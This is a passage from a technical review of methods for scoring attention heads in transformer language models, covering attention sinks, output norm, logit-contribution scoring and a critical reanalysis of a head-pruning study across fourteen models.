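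Value weighting also ignores the directions of the vectors. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to two tokens whose projected value vectors are (5, 0) and (−5, 0). Their contributions, (3, 0) and (−2, 0), mostly cancel, so the output is (1, 0). The value-weighted row is still (0.6, 0.4), the same as if both vectors were (5, 0) and the output were five times as long.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone address this with *contribution weights*, which measure how far each token's vector moves the output along its final direction. If $u_j = A_{ij}W_Ov_j$ is the vector that token $j$ adds and $h_i$ is their sum, the contribution weight is

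$$c_{ij}=\frac{h_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}$$

These weights sum to 1 but can be negative. In the example they are 3 and −2, so the second token removes two-thirds of what the first adds. Entropy needs non-negative numbers, but taking absolute values and rescaling gives (0.6, 0.4) again, which hides the cancellation. The sum of the absolute values before rescaling measures the cancellation. It is 5 here and would be 1 if no weight were negative.

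Cancellation matters particularly for sinks. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report that the value vectors of initial tokens point against those of other tokens, so a sink suppresses the small amounts that a head picks up from other tokens. In the first idle head in the table, if the three other tokens each add a vector of length 0.05 in the same direction and the sink adds one of length 0.097 in the opposite direction, the output has a length of 0.053. Treating the sink as adding nothing would give 0.15, almost three times as much.

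Their main tests support using value vectors, but the tests rank tokens, not heads. They set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero at every layer of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the change in perplexity. Contribution weights identified the important tokens best, followed by value-weighted attention and then raw attention weights. They left sink tokens out of the main comparison because removing those tokens disproportionately damages the results for the attention-based and value-weighted rankings. The comparison therefore shows that value vectors help rank ordinary tokens, but it does not show how well they correct a head's entropy for sinks.

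### Scoring only the tokens that matter

Another approach is to measure only a head's attention to tokens that should be relevant to the task. This is common in vision-language models, which process the tokens of an image and of a question about it together. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection*, look for "visual heads" that concentrate on the relevant part of the image.

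They first pick the key words of the question by comparing its token embeddings with one another. For each key word, they compute the variance of a head's attention weights over the image tokens, then add up these variances to get the head's score. In each layer where they apply the method, they treat the 6 highest-scoring heads out of 32 as visual heads.

Variance avoids the problem with rescaling, because it depends on how much attention the image gets as well as how concentrated it is. If a key word gives the $n$ image tokens a total weight of $s$, and $p_j$ is token $j$'s share of that total, the variance is

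$$\frac{s^2}{n}\Big(\sum_j p_j^2-\frac{1}{n}\Big)$$

The sum is large when a few image tokens get most of the attention. A head with 0.03 of its attention on the image scores 900 times lower than a head with 0.9 on the image, if both divide that attention among the image tokens in the same proportions. An attention sink outside the image therefore lowers the score.

A sink inside the image raises a head's attention variance. By Ma and colleagues' description, a head that concentrates on irrelevant parts of the image isn't a visual head, but its variance can be as high as a visual head's. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) describes an earlier method, VAR, that would correct for the effect of sinks because it selects heads partly by the share of their image attention that goes to non-sink tokens.

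Ma and colleagues tested the score by using the heads it selected to decide which image tokens to keep. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they cut the 576 image tokens to 16 at one layer, choosing the 16 by the attention of either all heads or only the visual heads. When they cut at the seventh layer, using only the visual heads gave an F1 score 13.7 points higher than using all heads on a test of whether the model correctly reports which objects are in an image. The difference was small when they cut at middle or deep layers, and it shrank when they counted more heads as visual.

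These results show that the attention of high-variance heads is a better guide to relevant image tokens in shallow layers. Ma and colleagues removed tokens and left the heads in place, so they didn't test whether the model needs those heads.

Other methods separate the amount of attention from its concentration. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) first discards heads whose total attention on the image is below a threshold. It then counts how often each remaining head is among the ten with the lowest spatial entropy, which is low when the attended parts of the image form a few clusters. If an idle head's attention sink is outside the image, the threshold keeps the little attention left on the image from counting as focus. The attention of the heads chosen most often tended to overlap more with the image region that the text described.

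*Beyond the Sink Token* selects heads again for every word the model generates, choosing those that give at least 20% of their attention to the image or at least 20% to the question and answer options. This suits heads that are idle on some tokens and active on others better than a fixed list does. On average, the method selected 8% to 19% of the heads in the layers where it was applied.

*Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) combines attention on the image, how concentrated that attention is, and the layer index in one score. Because the score includes the layer index, any agreement with head importance could come partly from depth.

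Changing what the heads attend to comes closer to measuring their function. *Gaze Heads* (2026) compares several ways of choosing heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, including total attention on the image, standardised within each layer. It forces the chosen heads' image attention onto one panel of an image, and does the same with 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35 as a control. This shows whether the heads can steer the model, but not whether the model fails without them.

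The relevant tokens in ordinary text are usually unknown, but in a retrieval test they are the tokens of a fact hidden in a long passage. Michalak and Abreu ran this test on RecurrentGemma-2B, which scored 50.3% with its attention unchanged. Setting the attention weights on the hidden fact to zero while the model wrote its answer lowered the score to 3.7%. Zeroing all the other weights instead, and leaving these unchanged, raised it to 85.7%. For this task, the model did not need to attend to anything else while answering, and some of that other attention lowered its score.

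Replacing the weights on the hidden fact with their average lowered the score to 3.7% again. The model therefore relied on the differences between the weights on the relevant tokens as well as their total. A pattern score restricted to those tokens would have to measure both, and it could still miss heads that do something other than retrieval.

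## What the size of a head's output can and cannot show

Output norm needs no correction for attention sinks, because the head output already combines the attention weights with the value vectors. In the four-token example, it separates the idle head from the active one, which entropy and maximum weight cannot do. The norm does this wherever the sink is. It also falls when value vectors cancel one another.

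### Where to measure the norm

For a text with $n$ tokens, the average output norm of head $h$ is

$$N_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert r_i\rVert$$

which researchers then average over texts. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses this version to score heads and zero ablation to measure their causal contribution.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tried the norm at the last position alone, $\lVert r_n\rVert$, because multiple-choice benchmarks read the model's answer from its prediction there. This score leaves out what a head writes at earlier positions, which later heads can carry to the last position. When each version flagged about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, 58% of the heads flagged by at least one version were flagged by both, the highest overlap between any two of their twelve scores.

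Either version can use the vector after the output projection, $h_i = W_O r_i$, instead of $r_i$. Multiplying a head's value matrix by 10 and dividing its output matrix by 10 makes the norm of $r_i$ ten times larger, but it doesn't change $h_i$, the vector the head writes into the residual stream. The norm of $h_i$ is therefore the better measure in principle. Trained models are unlikely to have matrices this unbalanced, because most training methods penalise large weights.

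Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measure before the projection because the full output matrix mixes all the heads' outputs, so contributions from different heads can cancel. But the matrix consists of one block per head, so each head's own $h_i$ is well defined. In a test on three models, where they measured made little difference to how many heads they could remove.

Measuring after the projection requires multiplying $r_i$ by the head's own block of the projection matrix. Cutting the attention layer's final output into equal pieces, one per head, doesn't isolate the heads, because every piece contains contributions from all of them. The same mistake distorts ablation results. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), zeroing these pieces on a copying task had effects that were almost uncorrelated with the effects of zeroing the heads themselves ($r = 0.057$), and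 the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

### Norms from different layers

Raw norms can differ greatly between layers. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that in Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector norm of 1.0 may be the largest in the first layer but the smallest in the last.

The effect of an output of a given length also depends on the layer. The vectors in the residual stream usually grow longer with depth, and each layer rescales them before using them. A head output of length 5 is half as long as a stream vector of length 10 but only a twentieth as long as one of length 100. In the second case, the output would have little effect on the next layer unless it pointed in a direction to which that layer is very sensitive.

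To compare heads across layers, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues use the layer-normalised score

$$\tilde N_h = \frac{N_h}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} N_k}$$

where the sum runs over the $m$ heads in the layer. A score of 0.1 means that the head's output norm is 10% of its layer's average.

In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the threshold that flags 15% of the heads was 0.457 on MMLU, 0.435 on PIQA and 0.473 on WinoGrande. It varied little between benchmarks, whereas the threshold for first-token weight more than tripled. The values are also surprisingly high, because the flagged heads include some that write almost half as much as the average head in their layer.

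Dividing by the layer's average removes any information about which layers matter, because the scores in a layer always average 1, even if every head in it is idle. One head with a very large output can also make the others look idle. Suppose seven heads have a norm of 1 and the eighth has a norm of 20. The average is 3.375, so the seven score 0.30 each, and a threshold of 0.4 would flag them all as idle. If the eighth head also had a norm of 1, the threshold would flag none. Dividing by the norm of the residual stream instead would avoid both problems, but it wouldn't correct for differences in how strongly later layers respond.

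### What a small output guarantees

Zero ablation moves a head's output by exactly the length of that output, which makes it possible to limit the damage. Join the head's outputs at all positions of a text into one long vector $a$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $a$. To first order, removing the head changes the loss by

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx -\,g\cdot a, \qquad |g\cdot a| \le \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert$$

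The gradient score is the average of $|g\cdot a|$ over texts. Choi and colleagues rewrite it as

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\cos\phi|\;\lVert g\rVert\;\lVert a\rVert\,\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradient and the output. Output norm keeps only the last of the three factors. It would rank heads in much the same order as the gradient score if the gradient had the same length, and the same angle to the output, for every head.

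Removing the head raises the loss if $g\cdot a$ is negative and lowers it if $g\cdot a$ is positive. Choi and colleagues say the reverse in a remark in their appendix, but their formula for the change in loss gives the signs stated here.

To cover complete removal, Choi and colleagues add a second-order term, which gives an upper limit on the damage from removing a set of heads $R$:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \le \sum_{h\in R} I_h + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{h\in R}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_h\rVert^2$$

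If the gradient of the loss with respect to a head's output $a$ is never longer than $G$, setting that output to zero can raise the loss on a text by at most $G\lVert a\rVert + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert a\rVert^2$. Here $\beta$ is the largest curvature of the loss, meaning the fastest the gradient can change as the outputs change.

Take $G = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$. Removing a head with a small output, $\lVert a\rVert = 0.1$, can raise the loss by at most 0.051. For a head with $\lVert a\rVert = 5$ the limit is 5.0, but the actual change could be anything below that, including zero or a decrease, so a large output does not show that removing the head would raise the loss.

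The limit for the small head depends on the gradient. If $G$ were 20 instead of 0.5, removing the head could raise the loss by about 2. The gradient can be that large when later layers amplify a small vector.

The limit is hard to calculate for a real model. Choi and colleagues give $\beta \le \tfrac14\lVert W_O\rVert^2$ for two-way classification, where $\lVert W_O\rVert$ is the most the output projection can stretch a vector. But they assume that the projection directly produces the scores the model uses to make its prediction. In a model with later layers, the curvature can be much larger. Their formula also covers heads in only one layer, while pruning usually removes heads from many.

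To argue that the second-order term is usually negligible, they assume that every head's gradient score is at least some fixed multiple of its output norm. This excludes heads whose output is large but nearly perpendicular to the gradient, and the second-order term matters most for those heads.

First-order estimates are only a rough guide in practice. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) computes one for each of a model's 1,600 heads in a single backward pass, but they agreed only moderately with exact ablation. The paper uses them to pick about 40 heads per decision for exact testing.

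### Large outputs that don't matter and small ones that do

Two heads' outputs can cancel each other. If one head writes (5, 0) and another writes (−5, 0) at the same position, each output has a norm of 5 but their sum is zero. Removing one head leaves the other's vector uncancelled, so both heads would seem important by single-head zero ablation as well as by output norm. Removing both heads changes nothing if they are in the same layer.

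Cancellation across layers is harder to interpret because the layers in between can use the first head's output before a later head cancels it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes heads in a four-layer model that consistently erase what an earlier head wrote, which may free space in the residual stream for other information. Cancellation can also be partial. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* studies a small model that predicts the next vector in a sequence. Heads in its lowest layer push the prediction in the right direction, and heads two layers up push it the opposite way. The paper's hypothesis is that the upper heads correct an overshoot. If so, the model needs both sets of heads, but the prediction depends on the difference between their outputs.

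Output norm also doesn't distinguish the constant part of a head's output from the part that varies with the input. With $\bar r$ as the head's average output,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar r\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r-\bar r\rVert^2$$

If the constant part of a head's output, $\bar r$, has length 4 and the varying part typically has length 0.1, the output norm is large, but mean ablation would hardly change the output. Subtracting $\bar r$ before taking the norm gives a score that corresponds to mean ablation. To make the model smaller, one could replace this head with a fixed vector, which takes almost no compute.

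Mean ablation isn't always the more informative test. In a pilot experiment for *Thinking Sparks!*, which tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition maths problems, the available versions of mean ablation barely distinguished between matched groups of five heads. The paper therefore uses zero ablation and treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

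The effect of removing a head depends on the direction of its output as well as its length. Suppose the gradient of the loss at some position is (−0.8, 0). Removing a head that writes (0.5, 0) raises the loss by about 0.4, while removing one that writes (0, 5) does not change the loss to first order, although its output is ten times as long.

Average output norm also underrates heads that are rarely active. A head with a norm of 0.1 on 99 tokens and 10 on the hundredth averages about 0.2, less than a head whose norm is always 0.3. But if removing the first head raises the loss on that one token by 5 nats, the average loss rises by 0.05 nats per token, which could easily exceed the effect of removing the second. The head in Llama-2-7B that is active on code and inactive on Wikipedia would be underrated this way on a mostly prose test set.

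The limit on the damage contains the squared length of the output, so the root mean square of the norms is probably a better average. It is 1.0 for the rare head and 0.3 for the constant one, which reverses their order. The largest norm over all positions would favour the rare head even more, but then a single odd token could decide a head's rank.

### Scoring a head by how far it raises the answer

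Taking direction into account requires knowing which direction matters. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) use the direction that raises the logit of the correct answer. They study questions about a fact hidden in a long text, where answering takes more than copying. For example, the fact connects a character named Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the model has to answer "Yuki" to a question that may share no words with the fact.

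Their score, LOCOS, starts from how much the head raises the answer's logit by attending to token $j$:

$$\phi_j = A_{tj}\; u_y\cdot W_O v_j$$

Here $t$ is the position where the model writes the answer and $u_y$ is the vector that turns the final residual stream into a logit for the answer token $y$. In one example, two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower". The first gives it an attention weight of 0.30 but writes a vector perpendicular to $u_y$, so it contributes about 0 to the logit for $y$. The second gives it a weight of only 0.08 but contributes 1.3.

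LOCOS then adds up the contributions from the hidden fact and subtracts the average contribution of a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text. In the paper's worked example, the 12 tokens of the fact contribute 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. Scaled to 12 tokens, 58.3 becomes 0.23, so the score is 4.47. A head that raises the answer's logit equally from every position scores 0, however large its total effect.

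The score was tested on six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters by disabling the highest-scoring heads. The table shows the results for 50 heads in Qwen3-8B on 800 new questions. The results are given in ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| How the 50 heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| Copying score, computed on these questions | 0.337 |
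| Copying score, computed on literal questions | 0.292 |
| LOCOS with attention weights in place of $\phi_j$ | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

The copying score is an earlier method that credits a head when its largest attention weight falls on the token the model then generates. Disabling random heads left ROUGE-L between 0.358 and 0.402.

The comparison with the copying score overstates how much direction adds, because LOCOS also selects heads by where in the text they attend. A fairer comparison is with the fourth row, which uses the same contrast but leaves out what the heads write. Adding direction lowers the result from 0.148 to 0.000. The gain was larger on Qwen3-32B (from 0.346 to 0.077), but the two scores were about equal on two models. On Gemma-3-27B, disabling 20 heads chosen by attention weights alone did more damage than disabling 20 chosen by LOCOS (0.118 compared with 0.369).

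Gema and colleagues didn't compare LOCOS with output norm, so their results don't show how much worse a ranking by norm would do. LOCOS requires a known answer and a known location for the relevant fact, while output norm can be computed on any text.

They describe disabling a head by replacing its query with an average query, so that its attention no longer depends on the current token, although an appendix on the implementation describes setting the query to zero. In both versions the head still adds a nonzero output, as it does with a flattened attention pattern, so unfamiliar vectors could have caused part of the collapse. However, disabling the same heads left factual recall and simple arithmetic close to normal, which suggests that the models weren't generally disrupted.

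Removing heads that raise the answer's logit will naturally lower it, so the result might also look circular. To test this, Gema and colleagues disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as raising the answer's logit strongly but from outside the hidden fact. Retrieval stayed near its normal level. If their description is right, a head can have a large output in the right direction and still not be needed for retrieval. But a head that lowers the answer's logit when it attends to the fact also gets a negative score, so the group may include both kinds.

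LOCOS measures only a head's direct effect on the answer and leaves out what later layers do with its output. Those layers can amplify the output, erase it, or turn a vector unrelated to the answer into a related one. Gema and colleagues also scored heads one at a time by copying each head's activity from a run with the hidden fact into a run without it. Only two of the ten highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B, and three of ten in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the LOCOS top ten. The researchers conclude that the LOCOS heads are important as a group but not necessarily individually.

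Smaller experiments give less clear support for using direction. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) compares choosing six heads to remove from a classifier by the direction of their output, by a separate measure of their contribution, and by both combined. For heads tied to correct positive answers, removing the heads chosen by both measures lost 257 of those answers, compared with 161 for direction alone and 117 for contribution alone. For heads tied to correct negative answers, direction alone lowered the F1 score most. All of the F1 losses were between 0.007 and 0.015, too small to separate the methods convincingly.

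### Outputs that lower the right answer

In the same experiment, removing the six heads chosen by direction for their role in correct negative answers added 47 correct negatives and lost 273 correct positives. Output norm can't show whether a head supports an answer or works against it.

A head with a large output can make the right answer less likely. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes an example, head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that word's logit. The right answer in the name-completion task is such a word, so the head lowers its logit too. The head's effect on the logits is large, so its output vector must also be long, because a vector's projection can't exceed its length.

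Removing L10H7 would therefore help on that task, but not necessarily on ordinary text. Most heads make the model's predictions more certain, but L10H7 lowers certainty more than any other head and reduces overconfidence. The paper suggests that reducing overconfidence may be its purpose, but also considers that such heads may exist to stop the model from naively copying earlier words.

How much such a head matters depends on the task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that a head of this kind was highly important for name completion but had a smaller effect on questions about the colours of objects. On the colour questions, the head gave a little attention to the colour words and to the answer in an earlier example, and most of the rest to the first token.

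A head can also help by lowering wrong answers. For a vector written directly to the final prediction, ignoring the last normalisation step, the gradient of the loss is

$$-(1-p_y)\,u_y + \sum_{v\neq y} p_v\,u_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Projecting onto the answer's direction $u_y$ alone leaves out the second term. Yet lowering the logit of every wrong token by 1 changes the probabilities exactly as much as raising the right one by 1. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found heads that work this way in a model trained on Sudoku. Each specialises in one part of the grid, such as a column, and lowers the logits of the digits already there. A score based only on the correct digit would give these heads too little credit, and so a score like LOCOS isn't a general replacement for output norm.

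### Weight norm

Some pruning methods use the size of a head's weights instead of the size of its output. Computing this weight norm requires no text, since it depends only on the trained parameters. Choi and colleagues included it as a baseline and removed the heads with the smallest weights first. The table shows the average score over their eight BERT tasks.

| Heads removed | Smallest weight norm | Random | Tasks on which weight norm did worse |
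|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.36 | 85.67 | 8 of 8 |
| 30% | 66.88 | 79.59 | 8 of 8 |
| 50% | 63.24 | 69.82 | 6 of 8 |

With 10% of the heads removed, accuracy on RTE, a two-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, was 49.82%, no better than guessing. With random removal, it was 70.76%.

Some of these figures have the same problem as the entropy results on SST-2. On MRPC, the pruned model reportedly agreed with the original on only 26.72% of examples at all three ratios, but its F1 was between 81 and 86. A model that disagreed with the original that often could score at most about 60, given the original's F1 of 91.35. The other tasks show the same pattern without this inconsistency, so weight norm probably did worse than random removal.

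Weight norm is a poor substitute for output norm. The value matrix limits how long a head's value vectors can be, but the output also depends on which tokens the head attends to. A head with large value weights writes almost nothing if it attends to a sink. Large query and key weights make attention sharper without necessarily making the output longer. Scaling the value matrix up and the output matrix down by the same factor doesn't change what the head writes, so two heads that behave identically can have different weight norms.

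## Comparing the scores by removing heads from fourteen language models

The scores can rank the heads of one model very differently. A practical way to compare them is to remove heads according to each score and see how many can go before the model loses accuracy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did this with twelve scores on fourteen language models. Their results favour output norm over scores based on attention weights, although their main comparison exaggerates the gap.

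### Models, scores and removals

The models come from three families. Four are the base versions (trained only to continue text) and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. Four are versions of OLMo-2-7B, the base model and three stages of its fine-tuning. The other six are Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, including two versions of the 7B model.

The table lists the six basic scores and what each one treats as a sign of an inactive head.

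| Score | Sign of an inactive head | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| First-token weight | High | Attention weights |
| Attention entropy | Low | Attention weights |
| Norm of the first token's value vector | Low | Value vectors |
| Average norm of the value vectors | Low | Value vectors |
| Output norm at the last position | Low | Both |
| Output norm averaged over positions | Low | Both |

Each score also has a layer-normalised version, making twelve scores in total. The two value-vector scores are the crudest, because they don't depend on where the head attends. In models where several heads share one set of keys and values, such as Llama-3.1-8B, these two scores are the same for every head that shares a set.

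Maximum attention weight isn't one of the twelve scores. Treating a high maximum as a sign of inactivity would flag heads that put a high weight on the first token, but also every head that focuses sharply on something useful.

To compare the scores fairly, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues made each one flag about the same number of heads. They collected the scores of all heads on questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, without using the answers, and set seven thresholds per score to flag roughly 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 30% of the heads.

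They then ran the models on MMLU with five solved examples in each prompt. In every forward pass, they scored the heads on the current input and set the outputs of the flagged heads to zero before the output projection. The reported share of removed heads is an average over questions. As a control, they removed heads at random.

They chose MMLU because, among benchmarks that don't need another language model as a judge, its scores agree best with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between two models' answers. They repeated the experiment on PIQA with no solved examples and on WinoGrande with five.

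They summarise each curve of accuracy against the share of heads removed by the area under it, which is larger when accuracy stays high over the whole range up to 30%, and by the largest share of heads that can be removed while accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's. These measures can rank scores differently. A score whose curve stays flat until 10% of heads are removed and then collapses does well on the second measure, but a score whose curve drops by 1.5% immediately and then stays level may have the larger area.

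### How far the scores agree

Before removing any heads, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues checked whether the scores flag the same ones. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 100 educational web pages, cut to random lengths between 10 and 3,000 tokens, and set each threshold to flag about 10% of the heads. For each pair of scores, they divided the number of heads that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged.

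The two versions of output norm had the highest overlap, 0.58. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so each score flags about 102. At an overlap of 0.58, both versions flag about 75 of the same heads, and each flags about 27 that the other doesn't. Two scores that flagged heads at random would share about ten, an overlap of 0.05.

A score and its layer-normalised version usually agreed more than unrelated scores did, but their agreement never exceeded 0.58. Dividing by the layer average therefore substantially changes which heads are selected, as one would expect if raw scores mostly reflect differences between layers.

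Low overlap shows only that the scores measure different things. One score might identify the inactive heads while the others flag important heads, or several scores might each identify a different part of the inactive set. Removing the heads can show which is the case.

### Which heads the models could lose

Layer-normalised output norm had the largest area under the curve on 8 of the 14 models and was in the top three on 13. If all twelve scores were equally good and the models independent, each score would on average come first on about 1.2 models and be in the top three on 3.5.

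The table shows the average share of heads that could be removed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The middle column is for first-token weight, the score used in earlier research on attention sinks. The next column uses the best of the other scores for each model.

| Benchmark | First-token weight | Best other score for each model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.6% | 12.2% | 7.6 |
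| WinoGrande | 6.9% | 14.5% | 7.6 |
| PIQA | 10.0% | 21.4% | 11.4 |

In a model with 1,024 heads, the MMLU result corresponds to removing 47 heads with first-token weight and 125 with the best other score. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues write in their abstract that relying on first-token weight would miss "more than 7% of inactive heads". The 7% is the difference in the first row, which is a share of all heads. First-token weight allows 62% fewer heads to be removed than the best other score.

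Entropy was not the best score for any model on any of the three benchmarks. First-token weight allowed the most removals on 3 of the 14 models, but it had the largest area on only 2. It was not among the three best scores for the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that first-token weight suits Llama and GPT-2 but that other families need a different score. GPT-2 was not one of the fourteen models, so the conclusion about that family is based on earlier research.

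The entry for Qwen2.5-14B looks wrong. Its accuracy change is given as −1.17, which is more than the 1% limit and much more than the 0.3% that the caption states for all models. The reported share of removable heads is therefore probably too high.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that normalising the output norm by layer helped, but whether they measured it before or after the output projection made little difference. The normalised score beat the raw one on at least the 8 models where it ranked first. This is probably because a single threshold on raw norms would remove most heads in layers with small norms and few elsewhere, though they didn't test this directly.

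### How the claim changed

The study first appeared in April 2025 as *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025). That version tested six models and mainly compared two rules. One flagged heads with a high first-token weight, and the other, called HONOR, flagged heads with a low layer-normalised output norm. The paper concluded that more than 10% of heads on average could be removed while keeping average accuracy within 0.5% of the original.

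The published version reports 12% within 1%. This is higher than the earlier figure, but the limit is twice as loose and the figure comes from choosing the best score for each model. The earlier figure comes from using output norm for every model, so it is a better guide to what someone would get by adopting output norm.

The first version also tested first-token weight less fairly. It tried only thresholds between 0.5 and 0.95, and on some combinations of model and task even 0.5 flagged too few heads. On OLMo-2-7B, the rule failed because the model's second sink lowered the weight on the first token. The published version chooses thresholds from each model's own scores, which corrects for weights that are lower overall. First-token weight still did worse, so the order in which it ranks the heads must be part of the problem.

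The first version presents HONOR as the more stable rule and gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. With one fixed threshold, the first-token rule flagged 4.2% of heads in OLMo-2-7B and 11.2% in Llama-3.2-3B. HONOR flagged 1.3% and 3.2%. The gap is smaller for HONOR in percentage points, but both rules flagged about 2.5 times as many heads in Llama as in OLMo, so the example doesn't show that HONOR is more stable. The published thresholds are better evidence of its stability, because those for output norm hardly changed between benchmarks.

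On Llama-3.1-8B, the two rules agreed more than the later overlap figures suggest. When both were set to flag about 14% of heads on MMLU, 68% of the sink heads flagged by first-token weight also had a low output norm, compared with 15% of heads picked at random. On three other benchmarks the figure was between 56% and 65%, so 35% to 44% of the heads flagged by first-token weight had output norms above the threshold.

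Another experiment in the first version suggests why. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues replaced the first token's value vector with zeros in every head of five consecutive layers at a time, and measured average accuracy on four benchmarks. In every model, accuracy fell most when they did this in early layers, with large drops in the Llama models. Doing it in later layers reduced accuracy only slightly in most models, but OLMo-2-7B was an exception.

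If the first token's value vector matters in early layers, an early head that attends to it heavily may be adding something the model uses. Scoring heads by first-token weight would still mark that head as unimportant, but scoring by output norm would not if the vector is long enough. The experiment changes all the heads in five layers at once, so it doesn't identify which heads are responsible. It also replaces a vector that hardly changes from text to text, so the damage may come from removing a constant that later layers depend on rather than from losing information.

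Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried three other rules that didn't work across all the models. One required both a high first-token weight and a short first value vector. Another used the weight on the second token and was designed for Qwen2.5-7B. The last added up the lengths of the value vectors, weighted by attention. They attribute its mixed results to differences in scale between models, which it doesn't correct for. This sum also overestimates the output norm whenever value vectors point in different directions, as with the value-weighted rows discussed earlier. Computing the actual output avoids this error and takes little extra work.

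### Heads that are inactive on some questions

These results depend heavily on choosing heads separately for each input. The first version counted how often each head's output norm fell below 47.8% of its layer's average on the 14,042 MMLU test questions.

| Model | Heads | Inactive on every question | Inactive on 95% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,024 | 1 | 16 (1.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 0 | 46 (4.5%) |
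| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 1 | 23 (3.4%) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1,024 | 1 | 29 (2.8%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 (0.8%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,920 | 12 | 36 (1.9%) |

At this threshold, about 14% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B are inactive on an average question. The 46 nearly always inactive heads contribute at most 4.5 of those 14 percentage points. Another 73% of the heads are each inactive on no more than 3% of questions, so they contribute at most 2.2 points. The remaining 22% of heads contribute at least 7 points, so on average they must be inactive on about a third of the questions or more.

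Most of that 14% can't safely be deleted permanently. The heads that can are closer to those in the last column, and even they might be active on text unlike exam questions.

The share of inactive heads varies with the type of text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured it in Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 educational web pages, each cut to 500 tokens. Pages with many inactive heads tended to be prose or conversation, while those with few tended to be technical, with code, formulas, citations, links or lists. The proportion of characters that were letters explained 29.5% of the variance in the share of inactive heads, and adding an estimate of how likely the text was to be English raised this to 35.8%.

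This fits the head in Llama-2-7B that is active on code and idle on Wikipedia. It also means that a share of inactive heads measured on English exam questions may be too high for a model that mostly writes programs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that fluent English leads to more active heads because models have seen so much of it, but in their data the share of inactive heads rose with both measures, which is the opposite.

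Heads can also become inactive or active during training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 109 published training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. Fewer than 0.1% of heads were inactive before 5 billion training tokens. The share then rose sharply, and at about 55 billion tokens it was above its final value of 16.5%. Some heads became inactive early and active again later, in one case (a head in layer 15) by about 2 trillion tokens.

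The starting value is low even though no head does anything useful yet, because the score compares each head only with others in its layer. The weights are random at the start of training, so the heads in a layer have outputs of similar length and almost none fall below half the average.

### How much of the 12.2% comes from choosing the best score

Comparing the best of eleven scores for each model with a single score favours the eleven, even if all the scores are equally good. The measured share for each score contains some error, and the highest of eleven measurements is more likely than a single measurement to have been raised by error.

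A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose removing some heads changes 1,400 of the 14,042 MMLU answers, each equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The net change then has a standard deviation of about 37 answers, or 0.27 percentage points of accuracy. If removing the first 8% of heads lowers accuracy by one point, an error of 0.27 points changes the share of heads that appears removable within the limit by about 2 percentage points. With eleven equally good scores and independent errors of that size, the best would on average appear to allow removing about 11% of heads instead of 8%.

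All the scores are tested on the same questions, so their errors are unlikely to be independent and the real bias is probably smaller. Using only seven thresholds, five points apart, adds more error. Layer-normalised output norm also does better than most of the other scores in the ranking results, so bias can't explain the whole gap. A cleaner comparison would report the share for layer-normalised output norm alone next to the share for first-token weight, or choose the best score for each model on one benchmark and report its result on another.

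The models are also less varied than their number suggests. Six of the fourteen are fine-tuned versions of others in the set, which leaves eight base models. Llama-3.2-3B was made by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, and in the first version the two had very similar maps of inactive heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changes the distribution of head scores, so the same score will often win for a base model and its fine-tuned versions.

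OLMo-2-7B counts four times in every average and count of first places. The first version also found that first-token weight fails on this model, so the gap between 4.6% and 12.2% probably depends heavily on it. For example, if the gap were 14 points on each OLMo model and 5 points on each of the other ten, the average would be 7.6 points, as reported. Counting OLMo once would lower it to 5.8.

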